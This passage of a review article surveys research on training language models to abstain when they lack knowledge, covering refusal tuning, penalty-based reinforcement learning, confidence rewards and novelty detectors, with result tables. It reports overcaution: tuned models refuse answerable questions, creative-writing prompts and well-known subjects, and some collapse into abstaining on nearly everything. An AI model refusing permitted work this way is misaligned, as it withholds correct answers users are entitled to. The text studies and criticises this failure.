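| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
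| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the ability carried over to new tasks, and training on more kinds of task helped even with the maths problems. But the predicted probabilities on new tasks were often badly wrong. The trivia-trained model predicted low probabilities for almost every story. On the maths problems, broader training mostly replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

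The predictions responded sensibly to new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Kadavath and colleagues trained two models on different pretraining data to test whether the predictions reflected more than a question's general difficulty. The first model's average prediction was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The second model averaged 48% on the questions only it answered correctly and 41% on those only the first did. The predictions therefore contained some information about each model's own knowledge, but not much.

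### Tuning on refusals

Kadavath and colleagues' predictions came from a separate output, so they did not appear in the model's reply. *R-Tuning* (2023) changes the reply itself. Developers find the questions a model answers incorrectly, replace the target answers with "I don't know", and tune the model on the result. In the original experiments, tuned models were more accurate on the questions they did answer.

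In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on questions unlike those in the tuning data. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and also tested it on trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, then the percentage on which it abstained. The last two rows show reinforcement learning methods.

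| Method | Natural Questions | Trivia | Biomedical | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 39 / 6 | 72 / 1 | 56 / 0 | 82 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25 / 57 | 55 / 36 | 28 / 66 | 10 / 88 |
| Fixed penalty for errors | 35 / 54 | 61 / 32 | 39 / 57 | 72 / 18 |
| KARL | 43 / 41 | 68 / 24 | 58 / 33 | 80 / 9 |

On biomedical questions, the refusal-tuned model lost half its correct answers, but its abstentions were selective: it was right on 81% of the questions it answered, up from 56% with a prompt alone. On multiple-choice questions, it abstained 88% of the time and was right on 84% of the rest, barely above its 82% before tuning, so its abstentions had little to do with what it knew. The change in question format seems to have mattered more than the change of field.

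The kind of error that refusal tuning teaches a model to avoid also matters. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divided Llama 3 8B's false answers into two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. If this changed the predicted answer substantially, the error came from an association with the name, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. If it changed the answer little, the model was guessing without using any knowledge of the subject. These guesses were mostly about obscure subjects.

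The researchers tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions where it had been guessing and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions where it had been guessing, but only 28% of those where a familiar association had misled it. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers instead tuned the model to refuse questions where an association had misled it, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

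Refusal tuning therefore seems to work best when the subject is unfamiliar, such as an invented name. It helps much less when the person is familiar but the model lacks a particular fact about them. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that tuned models can be too cautious or can still make things up. To reduce both problems, it uses the model's internal beliefs to choose training examples.

### Training only on what the model knows

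Ordinary tuning may encourage guessing. If an example reply contains facts the base model never learned, tuning trains the model to state things it does not know. Becker and colleagues therefore removed such facts. For each claim in a reply, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The researchers kept the claim only if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. If too little of the reply remained, they replaced it with a refusal.

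After this training, Qwen3 4B refused 66.3% of questions about invented concepts, up from 43.9% with ordinary tuning. But the published figures imply that it also refused about 27% of questions about real concepts, up from 12%. Its refusals, treated as a yes-or-no warning, improved from an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse questions of either kind.

A more controlled experiment suggests that the model was not only becoming more cautious. Becker and colleagues created three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied the share of factual claims in the other replies that were already known to the base model. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 requests after training on the set in which all the claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were.

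The three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so copying them cannot explain the difference. The model seems to have learned to refuse when it lacked knowledge only if its other training examples showed it answering from knowledge. The result comes from one base model, and the replies in the three sets also differed in length.

### Penalties that silence a model

Reinforcement learning can apply the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at 50%. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. *TIAR* instead gives abstention a reward of 1 − 2p, with p estimated from the model's recent success rate on the question.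 Abstaining then scores +1 if every recent attempt failed and −1 if every one succeeded.

Training with penalties can make a model abstain too often. In a common method, the model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions are above average and become more likely. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the most common kind of group affecting abstention contained only errors and abstentions. The model soon abstained on nearly everything. Once all eight replies are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question.

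Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, avoids this by first training mainly for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining on part of the data. It then rewards abstention only if none of the sampled replies is correct. KARL kept many more correct answers than the fixed penalty did on all four sets, as the table above shows. However, one lucky guess makes a question count as known. If each of eight replies has a 20% chance of being correct, at least one will be correct 83% of the time.

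Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, and its usual safeguard, explain mathematically why a model may not recover. Developers often add an anchor, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If a is the probability of answering, both the reward's effect and the anchor's pull on the decision to answer contain the factor

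a × (1 − a)

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The anchor therefore weakens when the model rarely answers, which is when it is needed. The analysis describes a simplified model and applies when answering every question would lose points on average. In a test on a real 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to stop the model from answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began answering again.

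The training method can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Some versions divide each reward's difference from the group's average by the spread of its rewards. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the result depends only on whether the answer was right. A penalty of 4.5, meant to set the threshold at 82%, then acts like a penalty of 1 and sets it at 50%.

Rewarding abstention too generously has a similar effect. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, the guaranteed reward was for answering "I don't know". Under their rule, a model that gets 70% of problems right is expected to keep answering if the reward for abstaining is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. No run below the threshold ended in near-total abstention.

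### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence, then letting separate software withhold answers below a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained Qwen2.5 7B to state its confidence using the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.04, while stating 90% gives −0.45. The model gains by choosing its best answer and accurately stating how likely that answer is to be right.

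The researchers trained the model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares this model with a second model trained only to be correct, and with a probe on the second model's last layer. Figures labelled "New" are averages over the six datasets.

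| Source of confidence | AUROC, trained task | AUROC, new | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Words, trained for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the correctness-only model | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Words, trained for correctness and confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

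The trained model separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on new tasks as on the one it was trained on. But its calibration error was seven times as large, so a stated confidence of 80% was a much less reliable estimate of its accuracy on new material. The predictions in Kadavath and colleagues' study were also much less well calibrated on new tasks. A developer who sets a confidence threshold using one field should therefore check it again in another.

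In this experiment, the model's verbal reports did better than a probe after training, which supports the view that probes usually do better partly because only they are trained. However, the probe read just one layer, so a better one might have matched the reports. The test also measured errors rather than unfamiliarity, and the base model may have seen material from all six public datasets in pretraining.

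### Recognising novelty or being told about it

A developer can also use a separate component to trigger a refusal or a search, without changing the model's training. Brzezinka's probes could plausibly do this for small models.

The trigger can also work without a trained probe. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, asked the same question in several wordings and checked whether the answers agreed. They combined this with a score for how improbable the question's wording was under the model. Adding that score improved error detection on all six datasets for Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model. For Llama 2 13B, it helped with reasoning questions but not with factual ones, where unfamiliar names would matter most.

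Mouchon's system passes the warning to the model in its prompt. When the external novelty score is below 0.35, the prompt tells the model that it knows the concept and should answer with confidence. Between 0.35 and 0.65, the model suggests an answer but says it is unsure. Above 0.65, it says the concept is new and asks the user to explain it. The thresholds have to be set carefully. In an early version, an unfamiliar image scored only 0.39, and the model began to invent an identification instead of asking.

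In this design, the model is told that an input is new rather than recognising this itself. If the detector gave the Eiffel Tower a high score, the prompt would instruct the model to say that the tower was new to it. This may not matter to a user who only needs a warning, but the statement "this is new to me" would be evidence about the detector's reference set rather than the model's training experience.

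The same applies when a model abstains because a search found nothing, though training can still affect how well the model uses that information. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains models to refuse when neither the model nor the documents it retrieves contain the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives search agents a larger reward for abstaining on questions they rarely get right, and reduces that reward if they start to refuse too much.

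Refusal tuning is harder to classify. Developers label the training questions that the model cannot answer, but the model gets no such labels for new questions. If it correctly abstains on a new name, it must be using something in the input or its own activations. That could be a signal of its own ignorance or a general estimate of how obscure the name is. Swapping the training labels between two models with different knowledge, as Kadavath and colleagues did for their predictions, would help distinguish these explanations.

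### When a warning costs too much

Training that reduces false statements usually removes true ones too. In Becker and colleagues' biography test, Qwen3 4B refused 252 of 500 requests after the knowledge-based training, compared with 4 after ordinary tuning. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were about people whom the ordinarily tuned model had described inaccurately, but a user would still lose the facts it had got right about them.

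The extra caution also affected prompts that weren't factual questions. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which don't depend on knowing a fact. In another test, it refused some questions about well-known subjects.

Too many needless refusals, like a detector's false alarms, make the useful ones easier to ignore. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions concern invented concepts and the rest concern real ones. At the rates implied by Becker and colleagues' results, the ordinary model would refuse 22 of the questions about invented concepts and about 111 of those about real ones, so one refusal in six would be correct. The more cautious model would refuse 33 and about 253, respectively, and only one refusal in nine would be correct. Users may respond by rephrasing the question until they get an answer.

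A refusal that explains the problem is more useful than a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models on questions that lack essential information. It gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on such a question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, and it subtracts a full point for abstaining on an answerable question. A similar reward could train a model to say which name it does not recognise and ask where the user found it.
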